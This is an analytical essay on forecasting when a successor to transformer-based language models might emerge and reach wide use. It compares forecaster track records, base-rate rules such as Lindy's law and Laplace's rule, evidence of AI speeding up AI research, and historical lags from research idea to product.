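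The panel now expects slightly larger effects from AI. Among the 264 panelists who answered the same question in 2025 and 2026, the average estimate of AI's impact by 2040 rose by 0.2 for experts and 0.39 for superforecasters on a ten-level scale.

The 2026 wave also asked what might enable or block AGI by 2040. The reasons panelists wrote in 2025 suggest some of the obstacles. Those who made low forecasts for the use of AI in science tended to think that unreliability and the difficulty of understanding how models work would hold it back. Some argued that a tool useful in every part of research would probably require a breakthrough in the underlying architecture.

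### Criticism of the scenario question

One of the panel's first questions described "slow", "moderate" and "rapid" progress by the end of 2030, and asked respondents to predict what percentage of the panel would then choose each description as the best match. The average expert's answer was 28% for slow and 23% for rapid progress. Murphy and colleagues at first presented these figures as the chances of the scenarios.

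Critics objected that a predicted share of votes is not a probability. An expert who is sure that 30% of the panel will choose "slow" would enter 30, and so would one who thinks 30% is only the most likely of many possible results. Neither answer gives the probability of slow progress. An expert who thinks there is a 60% chance of a breakthrough so obvious that everybody would choose "rapid" would not know whether to enter 60 or 100. The researchers later revised their paper to describe the result as a prediction of how the panel would vote. The 2026 AGI question also depends on the panel's opinion, but it avoids this problem because respondents gave the probability that a majority would agree.

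The other objection was that even the slow scenario included a great deal of progress. In it, AI could handle about half of all freelance programming jobs that take an experienced person eight hours, and household robots could make coffee and load a dishwasher. Murphy and colleagues nevertheless summarised it as a plateau close to current abilities. One of the researchers replied that respondents only had to choose the best match, so "slow" also covered futures with less progress than the description. That is a fair reading of the instructions, but the label "slow" may still have led people to treat the description as the minimum. Either way, the 28% is not a sound estimate of the chance that LLMs will stall.

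### Todd's scoring

Benjamin Todd, who writes about AI, scored 18 months of predictions in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (October 2026). Superforecasters and the public underestimated AI the most, AI experts underestimated it by less, and the heads of AI companies were slightly too optimistic. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined $90 billion in annualised revenue by the end of 2026, but by Todd's count the two companies reached $100 billion in July.

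Todd had been more optimistic than most, but he also underestimated progress. He predicted that models would score 32% by the end of 2026 on FrontierMath, a set of problems that might each take a doctoral student several days. Models reached 94% by September. The panel's median expert had expected 75% by 2030 on the benchmark's three easier tiers, and only 23% of the experts had expected a score of 90% or more by then. If Todd's figure covers the same tiers, models passed the median forecast more than four years early.

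A scorer who has long expected fast progress may choose measures that show it, but Todd's conclusion agrees with the tournament and with the institute's own reading of its panel. The company heads did relatively well, perhaps because they know about their laboratories' unreleased work. They were also predicting the results of plans they control, an advantage they would not have in predicting a method that somebody else invents.

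### What the misses imply for a successor

Nearly all of these misses concern what the existing kind of AI could do, but the reasons panelists gave for their Millennium Prize forecasts also address whether a new kind is needed. Panelists who gave low forecasts often argued that the current LLM paradigm could not do such mathematics. Several said it would take "entirely new architectures", and combinations of neural and symbolic methods came up more than once. Most panelists who gave high forecasts thought improved LLMs would be enough, especially with help from mathematicians and tools such as the proof checker Lean.

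The high forecasters were right. The mathematician worked with an LLM, and Lean checked the result. Lean was a symbolic addition to a language model, like the code tools that Marcus cited, much as the high forecasters had expected. In this case, people who underestimated LLMs also overestimated the need for a new architecture. Forecasts of a successor to LLMs often rest on claims about what LLMs cannot do, so a forecaster who was wrong about those claims has less reason to expect a successor.

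However, a new architecture could succeed without being necessary, and the forecasters' record gives some reason to think they would be slow to see one coming. 80,000 Hours concludes that the success of ChatGPT and other LLMs surprised researchers as much as everyone else. When ChatGPT was released, the transformer was five years old and GPT-3 had been available for two years, so the experts had failed to see how far a published idea would go. People who judge today's alternatives by their present results could make the same mistake. Raschka's small puzzle-solving models and the world models of LeCun's company might be at the stage that language models had reached in 2019.

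AI systems could also speed up the search for a new kind of AI. Sarma and colleagues regard how much AI accelerates AI research as the most relevant early sign of sudden gains. If forecasters have underestimated how useful LLMs are to researchers, they may also have overestimated how long researchers using them will take to find something better. On this view, the success of LLMs should make forecasters more confident that a new paradigm will arrive.

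The opposite argument starts from incentives. As long as adding computing power and better training to LLMs brings large gains, companies have little reason to risk money on an unproven design, and any rival has to catch up with a faster-moving leader. The two arguments differ over one quantity, which a formula makes clear. Let S be the event that a successor takes over by some date and F the event that LLMs keep improving fast. Then

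P(S) = P(S | F) × P(F) + P(S | not F) × P(not F),

where P(S | F) is the chance of a successor if LLMs keep improving fast. Past underestimates are a reason to raise P(F). Suppose that a successor has a 5% chance if LLMs keep improving and a 20% chance if they stall. Raising P(F) from 50% to 80% then lowers P(S) from 12.5% to 8%. If the two chances are the other way round, because strong LLMs help to invent their replacement, the same change raises P(S) from 12.5% to 17%. The forecasting record can inform P(F), but it contains almost nothing about which of the two conditional chances is larger.

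The methods that beat the forecasters do not help much here either. Extending a trend works for a test score that rises every few months, but Sarma and colleagues note that it cannot predict breakthroughs or plateaus. The no-change rule predicts every year that there will be no new paradigm, so it would be right in most years but miss the year one appeared. Asking the best short-term forecasters about the long term would not solve the problem. In the tournament, accuracy on the resolved questions had almost no relation to people's views on long-run risks, so the accurate forecasters did not share an outlook that others could adopt.

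The few resolved forecasts about architecture itself are evidence against the idea that people are too slow to expect a successor. Traders in Leo Gao's Manifold market, unlike the tournament's forecasters, were betting on whether the method would change. A year before the deadline they gave a change a 32% chance, far more than superforecasters in 2022 had given an olympiad gold medal, but by the end they had almost ruled it out. These traders expected a successor too soon, though one market is weak evidence.

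## Estimating how often a new paradigm arrives

The forecasting record contains little about changes of method, but AI's dominant method has changed a few times, which is enough for a rough base rate. The rules in this section estimate when something as important as deep learning or the transformer will next appear, not whether it will make reasoning more reliable.

### Lindy's law

Lindy's law is the rule of thumb that something will last about as long again as it already has. Scott Alexander applied it to AI in May 2026 in *New Paradigms Won't Save You*, a post on his blog Astral Codex Ten. He was responding to people who think that human-level AI needs a new paradigm and must therefore be far off. He dates the transformer to 2017, nine years before the post, and modern deep learning to 2010.

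The arithmetic rests on the assumption that we are observing the method at a random moment in its life. Suppose that it will last T years in all and is now t years old. The fraction t/T is then equally likely to take any value between 0 and 1. The method will last at least s more years if T is at least t + s, which is the same as t/T being at most t/(t + s). Therefore

P(the method lasts s more years) = t ÷ (t + s)

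and the chance of a successor within s years is s ÷ (t + s). This chance reaches 50% when s equals t, so the median wait is nine more years for the transformer and sixteen for deep learning. It reaches 25% when s is a third of t. That gives three years for the transformer and five and a third for deep learning, which Alexander rounds to five. Within four years, the chance of a successor is 4/13, or 31%, for the transformer and 4/20, or 20%, for deep learning.

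LeCun's Davos forecast ends in January 2030, about three years from now. By this rule, something as important as the transformer has about a one in four chance of appearing by then. LeCun predicted a much bigger change, that people would have stopped building AI systems around LLMs by then.

In Astral Codex Ten's *The Sigmoids Won't Save You*, Alexander defends the random-moment assumption with an example about geysers. If a sign says a geyser last erupted 100,000 years ago, an eruption in the next hour is very unlikely, because a visitor would have to have arrived at the very end of a very long cycle. If the sign says ten minutes ago, an eruption within the hour is likely, with a probability of 60/70, or 86%, under the formula. Alexander recommends the rule only for "conditions of true ignorance", and he admits he doesn't know what its underlying distribution would mean for AI.

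The physicist Carlton Caves criticized this kind of reasoning in *Predicting Future Duration from Present Age*. He showed that the random-moment argument holds for an observer who does not know the present age. Once the observer learns it, the argument no longer applies, and the estimate depends on what the observer already knew about how long such things last. For example, we don't expect a 90-year-old to live to 180, because we know how long people usually live. We know much less about how long AI methods usually last, so Lindy's law may be a reasonable default, but it is a substitute for that knowledge.

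Another version of the law gives quite different numbers. *Technosignatures longevity and Lindy's law* (2024), a paper on how long signals from alien civilisations might last, makes the average remaining life, rather than the median, proportional to the present age. If the average remaining life equals the present age, the chance of lasting s more years becomes (t/(t + s))². The transformer would then have a 52% chance of losing its place within four years, compared with 31% under the median version. Alexander writes that a process will continue "on average" for as long as it already has. But under the formula that produces his figures, a few extremely long lives make the average infinite, so the figures make sense only as medians.

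### Laplace's rule

The mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace devised a rule for estimating the chance that the sun will rise tomorrow, given only the number of days on which it has risen so far. For a new paradigm, the rule treats each year as a trial with a fixed but unknown chance of success. It adds one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to the real record, so after n years without a new paradigm, the chance of one next year is 1/(n + 2). The chance that none arrives in the next m years is

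(n + 1)/(n + 2) × (n + 2)/(n + 3) × … × (n + m)/(n + m + 1) = (n + 1)/(n + m + 1),

because everything cancels except the first numerator and the last denominator. The chance that at least one arrives is therefore m/(n + m + 1). With n = 9 and m = 4 this is 4/14, or 29%, and for deep learning it is 4/21, or 19%.

These figures are close to Lindy's because the two rules are almost the same. *A time-invariant version of Laplace's rule* (Sevilla and Erdil, 2022) points out that the rule's result depends on the length of a trial. In its example, a region has had no earthquake for ten years. The chance of another quiet decade is 2/3 if the decade is one trial, but 11/21, or 52%, if each year is a trial. For the transformer, switching from years to months raises the estimate from 28.6% to 30.6%, and as trials get shorter still, it approaches 4/13, or about 31%. The paper's corrected rule for an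 event that has not yet happened is the same formula as Lindy's law, so the agreement between 29% and 31% doesn't confirm either estimate.

*Limitations of Laplace's rule of succession*, by the researcher Tom Davidson, describes a worse problem. Before there is any evidence, the rule gives an event a 50% chance of happening in the first year. It would have given London's Gherkin tower a 50% chance of collapsing within a year of its completion in 2003. Epoch AI's *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* (2022) calculates that, under this rule, the scientists at Dartmouth in 1956 should have given human-level AI a 91% chance of arriving within ten years. When the rule is used to estimate the arrival of a new paradigm, the nine years of evidence since the transformer reduce this bias but don't remove it.

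### Davidson's semi-informative priors

*Semi-informative priors over AI timelines* (Davidson, 2021), a report for Open Philanthropy, replaced the 50% with a more sensible starting point. Davidson estimated the chance that researchers would develop AGI by 2036, given only that they had been trying since 1956 and had not yet succeeded. His method requires the chance of success in the first trial, the year in which serious attempts began, the definition of a trial, and a number that controls how quickly failures lower the estimate.

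In the simplest version, a first-year chance of 1/M falls to 1/(M + n) after n years of failure, and the chance of success within the next m years is m/(M + n + m − 1). Laplace's rule sets M = 2. Davidson's central value was M = 300, which gives a chance of about 4% by 2036. He based it on groups of comparable cases, such as ambitious technologies that a serious scientific field was trying to build and inventions that had transformed work and society.

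He also replaced the calendar year with other kinds of trial. The central estimate rises to 8% if a trial is a 1% increase in the total work done by AI researchers, and to 15% if a trial is a 1% increase in the computing power used for the largest AI system. Both quantities were growing fast, so the years to 2036 would contain many more trials than the same number of earlier years. After weighting the versions and allowing a 10% chance that AGI is impossible, he arrived at 8%, with a plausible range of 1% to 18%.

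These estimates are for AGI, which had never happened, and they can't be applied to a successor to the transformer, but the method can. Suppose a forecaster in 2017 gave a successor a one in ten chance of appearing in the first year. After nine years without one, the chance of one appearing within the next four is 4/22, or 18%. Starting from one in five gives 24%, and starting from one in twenty gives 12.5%. All three are below Laplace's 29%, and they differ only because of the starting guess.

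That is the main weakness of the method. A commenter on a reposted copy of Epoch AI's summary called the method useless because research has no clear "first trial" whose chance of success could determine everything afterwards. Davidson's answer is that the trials need not be real, since the method amounts to a probability distribution over how much time or effort the goal will take. This answers the objection, but somebody still has to choose the distribution, and for a new AI paradigm there are very few past cases to base it on.

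### Counting insights

Another approach is to count discoveries. In 2018 the Median Group, a research group, compiled a list of the technical insights behind modern AI, going back as far as China's Han dynasty, and built an interactive model from it. According to Epoch AI's review of timeline models, the model estimates the pace of discovery from insights since 1945 that were at least as significant as the LSTM, the leading kind of recurrent network before the transformer. The user then guesses what share of the insights needed for AGI has already been found, or uses a built-in distribution instead. If the list held 100 insights, the pace were 1.5 a year and the user guessed that 100 was half the number needed for AGI, the other 100 would take about 67 years.

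According to Epoch AI's summary, the model puts the chance of AGI at 4% by 2030, 8% by 2050 and 15% by 2100, with a median arrival date after the year 3000. When Epoch's staff weighted five models by how much they trusted them, they gave this one only 0.03, compared with 0.28 for Davidson's. One reason to doubt the model is that it assumes a constant pace of discovery, which is too optimistic if researchers have already found the easy insights and too pessimistic if growing investment speeds up discovery.

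The model also deliberately separates insights from computing power. Hinton credits the success of neural networks in 2012 mainly to faster computers and more data. The central idea was decades old by then, so a list of insights would have given little warning of that success. Still, a forecaster who wants to know when the transformer will have a successor has to predict only one more insight of the right size, and doesn't have to guess how many AGI requires. The forecaster then needs to know how often insights of that size have appeared.

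### Which past changes count

Alexander's list of landmarks on the way to today's LLMs has six entries: neural networks (1950s), the multi-layer perceptron (1967), modern deep learning (2010), the transformer (2017), chatbots trained on human feedback (2022) and written reasoning (2024). Sevilla and Erdil provide a formula for lists like this. If k shifts occurred in a fixed period of W years, then

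P(no shift in the next s years) = (W ÷ (W + s))^(k + 1),

where the extra 1 is an imaginary success like Laplace's. From the founding of the field in 1956 to 2026, W is 70. Alexander's six entries then give 1 − (70/74)⁷, a 32% chance of another within four years.

A stricter list would include only changes in the method behind the strongest general systems. It would exclude the neural networks of the 1950s and 1960s, which were not that method, and the changes of 2022 and 2024, which affected how developers train and use LLMs but did not replace them. That leaves deep learning and the transformer, and the chance falls to 15%. Also counting the move from hand-written rules to statistical methods around the 1990s would raise it to 20%.

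| What has to happen again | Period | Chance within four years |
|---|---|---|
| Any of Alexander's six landmarks | 1956–2026 | 32% |
| Any of his four landmarks since 2010 | 2010–2026 | 59% |
| A change of dominant method (two so far) | 1956–2026 | 15% |
| The same, with the move to statistics (three so far) | 1956–2026 | 20% |
| Something like the transformer (Lindy's law) | since 2017 | 31% |
| Something like deep learning (Lindy's law) | since 2010 | 20% |

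The 59% comes from a variant of the formula for periods that begin with one of the events, which uses the exponent k instead of k + 1. It is the highest figure in the table, but another event like the introduction of written reasoning could happen entirely within LLMs, in which case it would not fulfil a prediction of a non-LLM breakthrough.

Sevilla and Erdil acknowledge that the imaginary success makes the estimates aggressive. Leaving it out, as they do in their worked example on earthquakes in Chile, lowers the 32% to 28% and the 15% to 11%. The choice of list changes the estimates much more than this correction does.

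The gaps between Alexander's last five landmarks are 43, 7, 5 and 2 years. Progress may have accelerated, but recent steps also tend to look larger than they will in retrospect. A similar list written in the 1980s would probably have included expert systems, which are missing from Alexander's because they did not lead to LLMs.

The starting date is uncertain too. Alexander counts from the transformer's publication in 2017, but few people then could have known that it would become the dominant design. A paper from 2024 may turn out to have introduced its successor, in which case the nine years since 2017 did not pass without a new paradigm. A forecaster could instead count from 2020, when OpenAI introduced GPT-3 and showed how capable a large transformer could be. Lindy's law then gives a 4/10, or 40%, chance that the next method will have its breakthrough, rather than its first publication,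 within four years.

### Is the rate changing?

All these rules assume that the hazard rate, meaning the chance of a successor in the next year, is constant but unknown. Under Lindy's law, the estimated rate still falls as the transformer ages, because a longer wait suggests that such changes are rare. The estimate is 1/10 now and will be 1/14 if the transformer lasts another four years. If the real rate is rising or falling, the estimate will be wrong.

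Alexander thinks the rate is rising. New ideas may get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, but a growing field has more people looking, and he believes the two effects usually cancel out. Since the number of AI researchers has grown unusually fast, he treats Lindy's law as an upper limit on the wait. If research effort doubles every five years and the law applies to total effort instead of calendar time, the chance of a successor to the transformer within four years is 51% rather than 31%. That assumes ideas don't get harder to find. If difficulty grows as fast as effort, the chance is still 31%.

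AI systems that do research could push the rate up further. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) reports that by May, Claude was writing more than 80% of the code added to the company's main codebase. In a poll of 130 research staff, the median respondent estimated about four times as much output, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. Engineers were adding eight times as much code per day as in 2024, but HotHardware's *Claude Is Rapidly Building Its Own AI Successor* notes that Anthropic acknowledged this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity.

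If the fourfold gain applied to the whole search for a new paradigm, four calendar years would contain sixteen years of work at the old pace, and Lindy's law would give a chance of 16/25, or 64%. If AI speeds up only half of the work fourfold, and choosing ideas and waiting for experiments take as long as before, the overall speed-up is 1.6 times and the chance is 42%. The second assumption seems closer to Anthropic's evidence, because the gains are uneven. BeInCrypto's *Anthropic Admits AI Is Learning to Build Better AI Faster Than Expected* describes a test in which the company gives a model code that trains a small AI and asks for a faster version. The average speed-up rose from 3 times in May 2025 to 52 times in April 2026. In a test of research judgement, models saw a research session up to the point where the researcher was about to take a wrong turn, and had to choose the next step.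 Mythos Preview chose a better one 64% of the time, compared with 51% for the older Opus 4.5. Finding a new paradigm probably depends more on this kind of judgement than on fast code.

Judgement may improve quickly as well. According to *RSI Is the New AGI*, Claude Code's success rate on open-ended problems rose from under 20% in September 2025 to 76% in May 2026. Anthropic thinks AI will most likely keep accelerating the work while people remain in charge of research on new models. Its co-founder Jack Clark goes further in Axios' *Anthropic warns AI could soon help build its own successors* (2026), arguing that each version of Claude could soon build the next without human involvement.

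AI agents already search for better designs, but so far they have mostly improved existing ones. Dubach's *The Last Architecture Designed by Hand* describes a program, released by the researcher Andrej Karpathy in March 2026, in which an AI agent edits training code, runs five-minute experiments and keeps the changes that work. The agent found about 20 changes that together cut the time needed to train a model to GPT-2's level by 11%. Google's AlphaEvolve made one part of Gemini's software 23% faster, which shortened Gemini's training by 1%. doubleAI's *Can LLMs redesign themselves as they train?* (2026) describes an agent that inspects a small language model during training and can change the model's data, objective or architecture. That agent also starts from a language model, so its improvements go first to the existing paradigm.

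Agents can also carry out whole research projects. *Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research* (Clune, 2026) presents a system that thinks of ideas, runs experiments and writes up the results. One of the system's papers passed the first round of review at a workshop of a major machine-learning conference. The workshop accepts 70% of submissions, so this is a low bar, and passing it does not show that the system can find an idea as important as the transformer.

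Estimates of the effect of AI-run research depend heavily on the details of the model. AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) reports that its median date for fully automated coding moved by three to five years, mainly because of better modelling of automated AI research, which changed the group's views more than new evidence did. Sarma and colleagues instead suggest watching for a threshold. They say forecasters who expect slow progress should revise their assumptions if AI substantially automates more than half of AI research.

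However, laboratories are reluctant to abandon a method that still improves, as Alexander himself argues. He thinks new paradigms have been useful when an old one could no longer turn more computing power into better results. If LLMs stall, he expects a few months of confusion while companies try out the proposals they already have, before progress resumes.

This fits poorly with his use of Lindy's law. If he is right about the laboratories, the chance of a new paradigm in any given year is low while LLMs improve and jumps when they stop. The age of the transformer then matters little, and the forecast depends almost entirely on when LLMs will stall. His estimate of a few months may also be too short. On his own list, 43 years passed between the multi-layer perceptron and modern deep learning, even though the basic idea was available throughout. Companies now have the computing power that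 was missing then, which is a good reason to expect a shorter gap, but only if one of the existing proposals works.

Some people are looking for a successor while LLMs are still improving. Dubach quotes OpenAI's Sam Altman betting that there is another architecture to find that would be "as big of a gain as transformers were over LSTMs". *After Leaving OpenAI and Google, Two Large-Model Leaders Turn to the Next Architecture* (2026), an article in the Chinese technology outlet Jiqizhixin, reports that Jerry Tworek, once one of OpenAI's firmest believers in reinforcement learning, has concluded that it did not lead to AGI. Like LeCun, he left a large company to work on new architectures. These efforts weaken the argument that nobody will invent a successor while LLMs improve, but a small company would still need a great deal of computing power to show that its design works at full scale.

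A method can also reach its limit without being replaced. Alexander's post on geysers describes how aircraft speed records rose through three or four generations of engines, as each new type replaced one that had reached its limit. The last type peaked at about 3,500 kilometres an hour, and the record still stands because there was too little economic or political will to develop anything faster.

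## How long an AI idea takes to reach practice

LeCun's Davos forecast is about what people will be using in January 2030, so it depends on both when the new idea appears and the research-to-practice lag, the time from an idea's first publication to its wide use in products. Researchers have studied such lags for longer in medicine and computing than in AI.

### Seventeen years in medicine

Health researchers often say that new evidence takes 17 years on average to reach clinical practice. *The answer is 17 years, what is the question* (Morris, Wooding and Grant, 2011) reviewed 23 papers on such delays and found that three studies had reached this figure by measuring different things. One added up earlier estimates for successive stages between original research and use in practice. Another traced the papers behind five advances in the care of newborn babies back through four generations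 of citations, which spanned 13 years for one advance, 21 for another and 17 for the other three. The third gave 17 years as the longest time from the discovery of a drug to its sale.

The first total, 17 years, should also be a range of 17 to 23 years, because one of its stages took anywhere from 6 to 13. Individual cases vary far more. For one group of highly cited treatments, the middle half of the delays between first description and first specific use spanned 221 years. Doctors sometimes don't wait for evidence. For 25 years they gave heart attack patients lidocaine as a preventive measure without any evidence that it worked.

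Morris and colleagues suspect that the three studies may agree partly because citation indexes, other records and people's memories do not reach back far enough to capture the longest delays. Studies of lags in a young field such as modern AI have the same problem.

*The Dual Frontier*, a 2017 paper in *Science* by Mohammad Ahmadpoor and Benjamin Jones, used citations to connect 4.8 million US patents with 32 million research articles and counted the fewest steps between them. An article that a patent cites is one step away, and an article cited by that article is two steps away. About 80% of the articles that had any citations connected to a later patent, and 61% of patents connected back to an article, typically over two to four steps. The paper counted steps rather than years, and companies never use many of their patents, so its results don't show how long an AI idea takes to reach practice.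 They do suggest that the first paper on an idea is often several papers behind the one that inventors read, which makes it hard to date the idea's origin.

### From computing research to industries

The best-known evidence on computing is a chart that the US National Research Council first published in 1995, nicknamed "tire tracks" for its appearance. Each track follows one field, such as graphics or databases, with separate lines for university research, company research, the period after the first significant products, and the point at which annual revenue passed $1 billion (National Research Council, *Continuing Innovation in Information Technology*, 2012). Lazowska (2004), in *The IT Innovation Ecosystem*, counted 19 such industries in the 2003 version.

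The National Research Council's *Innovation in Information Technology* (2003) repeats the conclusion of the 1995 report that "at least 10 years, more often 15" pass between the first research on a major idea and commercial success. It also describes the time from first concept to successful market as "measured in decades" in every case on its chart, and its examples fit that description better. Serious work on speech recognition began in the early 1970s, but the first successful program for recognising continuous speech on a personal computer came in 1997. Methods for shading three-dimensional images date from the 1960s and reached consumer products in the 1990s. The difference between 10 to 15 years and 25 to 30 presumably depends on which early research is counted as the start.

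The committee picked its examples by judgement, and every field on the chart had become a large industry, so the chart can show how long successful research took but not how often research succeeds. The latest update, the National Academies' *Information Technology Innovation* (2020), no longer gives a typical figure. It describes timescales that vary widely and uses neural networks as its main example of a field that revived after a long decline.

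### Brooks's four time scales

In August 2026 Brooks described four time scales that he thinks people confuse when they predict technology. In his account, a research idea takes ten to twenty years, and sometimes much longer, to reach a really solid laboratory demonstration. Hype can then build within months. He writes that no bus in San Francisco advertised AI agents in mid-2025, but by the time of his post it was hard to find a bus with AI advertising that did not mention them. Even software then typically takes 20 years or more to spread widely, and hardware takes longer. Reshaping the economy takes over 50 years of deployment at scale.

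Adding his first and third time scales gives 30 to 40 years from idea to mass use. By that measure, a successor to language models first described in 2026 would reach most users between about 2056 and 2066.

Brooks's account of research fits the history of neural networks. The first mathematical model of a neuron dates from 1943, the kind still in use from 1960, and the breakthrough in image recognition from 2012. His figure for software is harder to apply to a new kind of AI. His example is Unix, an operating system that Bell Labs began in 1969. Its free descendant Linux appeared in 1991, and Microsoft adopted it only in 2012. Companies had to rebuild their own systems to change operating systems, and many didn't want to. OpenAI or Google can replace the model behind a chatbot overnight, and the user still types into the same box. Businesses that want to reorganise their work around a more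 reliable model may well need Brooks's 20 years, but LeCun's forecast could come true without that reorganisation.

### Eight ideas in AI

Measuring the lag between an AI idea and its mass use requires choosing a founding paper for each idea and deciding what counts as mass use. The table below counts an idea as in mass use once it was part of a product with tens of millions of users.

| Idea | First paper | First large success | First mass use | Lag in years |
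|---|---|---|---|---|
| Backpropagation | 1986 | 1990s, reading bank cheques | 2012, speech recognition on Android phones | 26 |
| Mixture of experts | 1991 | 2017, a Google language model with 137 billion weights | 2025, DeepSeek's chatbot | 34 |
| LSTM networks | 1997 | 2009, handwriting recognition contests | 2015, Google's voice search | 18 |
| Attention | 2014 | 2016, Google's neural translation system | 2016, Google Translate | 2 |
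| Transformer | 2017 | 2018, Google's BERT model | 2019, Google Search | 2 |
| Learning from human feedback | 2017 | 2022, OpenAI's InstructGPT | 2022, ChatGPT | 5 |
| State space models | 2021 | 2023, Mamba | None known | More than 5 |
| Chain-of-thought reasoning | 2022 | 2024, OpenAI's o1 | 2025, DeepSeek's chatbot | 3 |

Several of these dates are debatable. The essay *The Hardware Lottery* (Hooker, 2020) dates backpropagation to 1963 and lists two later reinventions. The table uses 1986, when David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams showed in *Nature* that it could train the hidden layers of a network. The cheque readers of the 1990s could count as mass use, since they read cheques written by millions of people. Many people believe that GPT-4 used a mixture of experts in 2023, but OpenAI has not confirmed it. Researchers had trained software on human judgements before 2017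 and made models write out intermediate steps before 2022, but the papers from those years started the lines of work that led to today's products.

Seven of the eight ideas have reached mass use. Their lags are 2, 2, 3, 5, 18, 26 and 34 years, so the median is 5. The disputed dates do not change the median. Backpropagation's lag would be 49 years from Hooker's date and about 10 if the cheque readers counted, but both are above the median. Alexander measures the transformer's lag to ChatGPT, which makes it 5 years and leaves the median at 5.

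Leaving out state space models lowers the median, because they have not yet reached mass use. The median of all eight ideas will be 5.5 years if they do so in 2027, and 11.5 years if they never do.

### Is the wait getting shorter?

The three ideas from before 2000 took 18, 26 and 34 years to reach practice, while the four successful ones since 2014 took between 2 and 5. Part of this gap exists because slow recent ideas have not had time to succeed. An idea from 2014 can have waited at most 12 years so far, and one from 2016 that takes 30 years will not reach practice until 2046.

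The older lags also ended for much the same reason. Backpropagation, LSTM networks and mixture of experts all reached mass use between 2012 and 2025, after researchers had powerful graphics chips and very large data sets. Hooker gives the example of a Google team that used 16,000 ordinary processor cores in 2012 to train a network that recognised cats. A year later another team did the same task with two such cores and four graphics chips. One improvement in computing therefore accounts for much of the difference between the old lags and the new, and it is not a steady trend that will shorten the next lag by the same amount.

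Still, some of the acceleration is probably real. Google could add attention to Translate and BERT to Search by changing software on its own servers, and both products already had hundreds of millions of users. Scientists are also taking up finished models faster. *When Technology Outruns Science* cites an analysis of 62 language models and more than 108,000 papers that cited them, in which each later release year was associated with a 27% reduction in the time a model took to reach its peak use in research. That analysis covers only the adoption of finished models, which is the last and easiest step between a first paper and practical use.

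One exception, from medicine, is the COVID-19 vaccine. *From COVID-19 research to vaccine application* (2020) discusses whether a vaccine could take 17 months instead of 17 years, and the first ones reached the public within a year of the virus's identification. Money and urgency greatly shortened the final stage, but scientists had been working on the underlying technology for decades and had already published the ideas behind it.

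### The ideas that never arrived

The table's eight ideas were included because they worked or still might, and it omits the thousands of published designs that led nowhere. The median of five years therefore describes only successful ideas. It does not mean that a promising new idea has an even chance of being in wide use within five years. If more than half of all promising ideas never reach practice, the median wait over all of them is infinite.

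The writer Gwern has compiled a bibliography of attempts to avoid the heavy computation of full attention in transformers, whether or not they succeeded. It lists dozens of papers, most of them from 2018 to 2022. As of mid-2023, Gwern judged that none had replaced the standard transformer in more than a few niches. Gwern also cites a 2021 comparison of many proposed changes to the transformer, which found smaller gains than their inventors had reported.

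The hybrid models of 2025 weakened that conclusion, but they still used the transformer's attention alongside the alternatives. A list like this gives a much lower success rate than a table of famous ideas, and it is a better guide to a new paper's chances of success.

### Does a new design have to be scaled up from nothing?

Alexander argues in Astral Codex Ten that the next lag between idea and practice will be short. Five years passed between the transformer and ChatGPT, he writes, but most of that time went on scaling up, which companies have already done. If somebody invents a new paradigm in 2030, any leading laboratory willing to bet on it can quickly give it enough computing power to train models the size of the human brain.

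The dates support about half of this argument. The transformer paper appeared in June 2017 and the paper on GPT-3, which had 175 billion weights, in May 2020, so making transformers much larger took nearly three years. ChatGPT followed two and a half years later. OpenAI spent much of that time learning to make a large model follow instructions, partly by training it on human feedback, and turning it into a product. Other developers can now reuse those methods for any new model that writes text. It is less clear that the methods would work for a world model, which may not produce any text to correct.

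Chain-of-thought reasoning is a good test of Alexander's claim because the idea came after companies had scaled up. Google researchers published it in January 2022, OpenAI released o1, which uses it, in September 2024, and free chatbots had it by January 2025. The idea took three years to reach them even though it needed no new architecture or chips and the large models it improves already existed. A new kind of AI would need at least as much work, so three years is probably close to the shortest plausible lag, unless AI systems speed up the work considerably.

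Small experiments cannot settle whether a design is worth scaling. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) compares how much computation LSTM networks and transformers need to reach the same prediction error. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much for a loose target and 29 times as much for a stricter one, so a comparison of small models would have shown only about a quarter of the transformer's advantage at larger scale. Small tests could also underrate a successor to the transformer, or make an inferior design look competitive until someone pays for a large training run. According to Hooker, training GPT-3 cost an estimated $12 million or more, and developers now spend far more on their leading models.

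An idea's success at scale also depends on more than its design. MiniMax (2025) said it returned to full attention because more efficient attention "still has some way to go" before it could definitively beat full attention in a real product. LMSYS (2025), a group that develops software for running language models, concluded that evaluation, data and infrastructure all have to mature along with the algorithm. VentureBeat's *MiniMax teases upcoming M3 model with new sparse attention mechanism* reports that MiniMax then changed course again and chose a new form of sparse attention for its next model. The company already had the computing power and trained staff, and it still needed three generations of models to work through the question.

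Alexander's argument also depends on a laboratory being "willing to bet", but he expects leading laboratories not to risk a new paradigm while language models keep improving. If he is right, the new design may have to wait for computing power although it will be plentiful.

### Chips built for the current design

Hooker argues in her essay that an idea can also be delayed by a lack of suitable technology. She uses the term "hardware lottery" for cases in which a research idea wins because it suits the available hardware and software, not because it is better than its rivals. Neural networks lost this lottery for decades. They consist mainly of matrix multiplications, which ordinary processors handle slowly because data has to pass through a single channel between processor and memory. Graphics chips, developed for video games and films, turned out to do this work very well.

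Capsule networks, the alternative Hinton proposed in 2017, are a more recent example. Their operations run reasonably well on ordinary processors, but Hooker reports that they become much slower on graphics chips and on specialised chips built for matrix multiplication. This may have hurt the design's chances, but *The Giant Hippocampus* (2026) makes the general point that losing the hardware lottery doesn't prove a design was better. The lottery affects which ideas are practical for many people to test, so a popular design can look inevitable when it was partly just convenient.

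Chipmakers have since made transformers, the current design, even cheaper to run. According to *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026), Nvidia's H100 chip of 2022 had a component called the Transformer Engine. *Vision-centric generative AI models* (2026) describes Nvidia's next generation, Blackwell, as a full commitment by the industry to transformer-like workloads. *Beyond Moore's Law* (2025) warns that such chips could lock in transformers at the expense of text diffusion models. Text diffusion is an odd example, because many diffusion models use transformers, and *Vision-centric generative AI models* lists diffusion transformers among the workloads Blackwell was built for.

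The transformer's history partly eases the worry. The transformer succeeded first and the Transformer Engine came five years later, so a good design does not need its own chips if it can use existing ones. *Vision-centric generative AI models* similarly finds that, for image generators, hardware repeatedly followed choices that model designers had already made.

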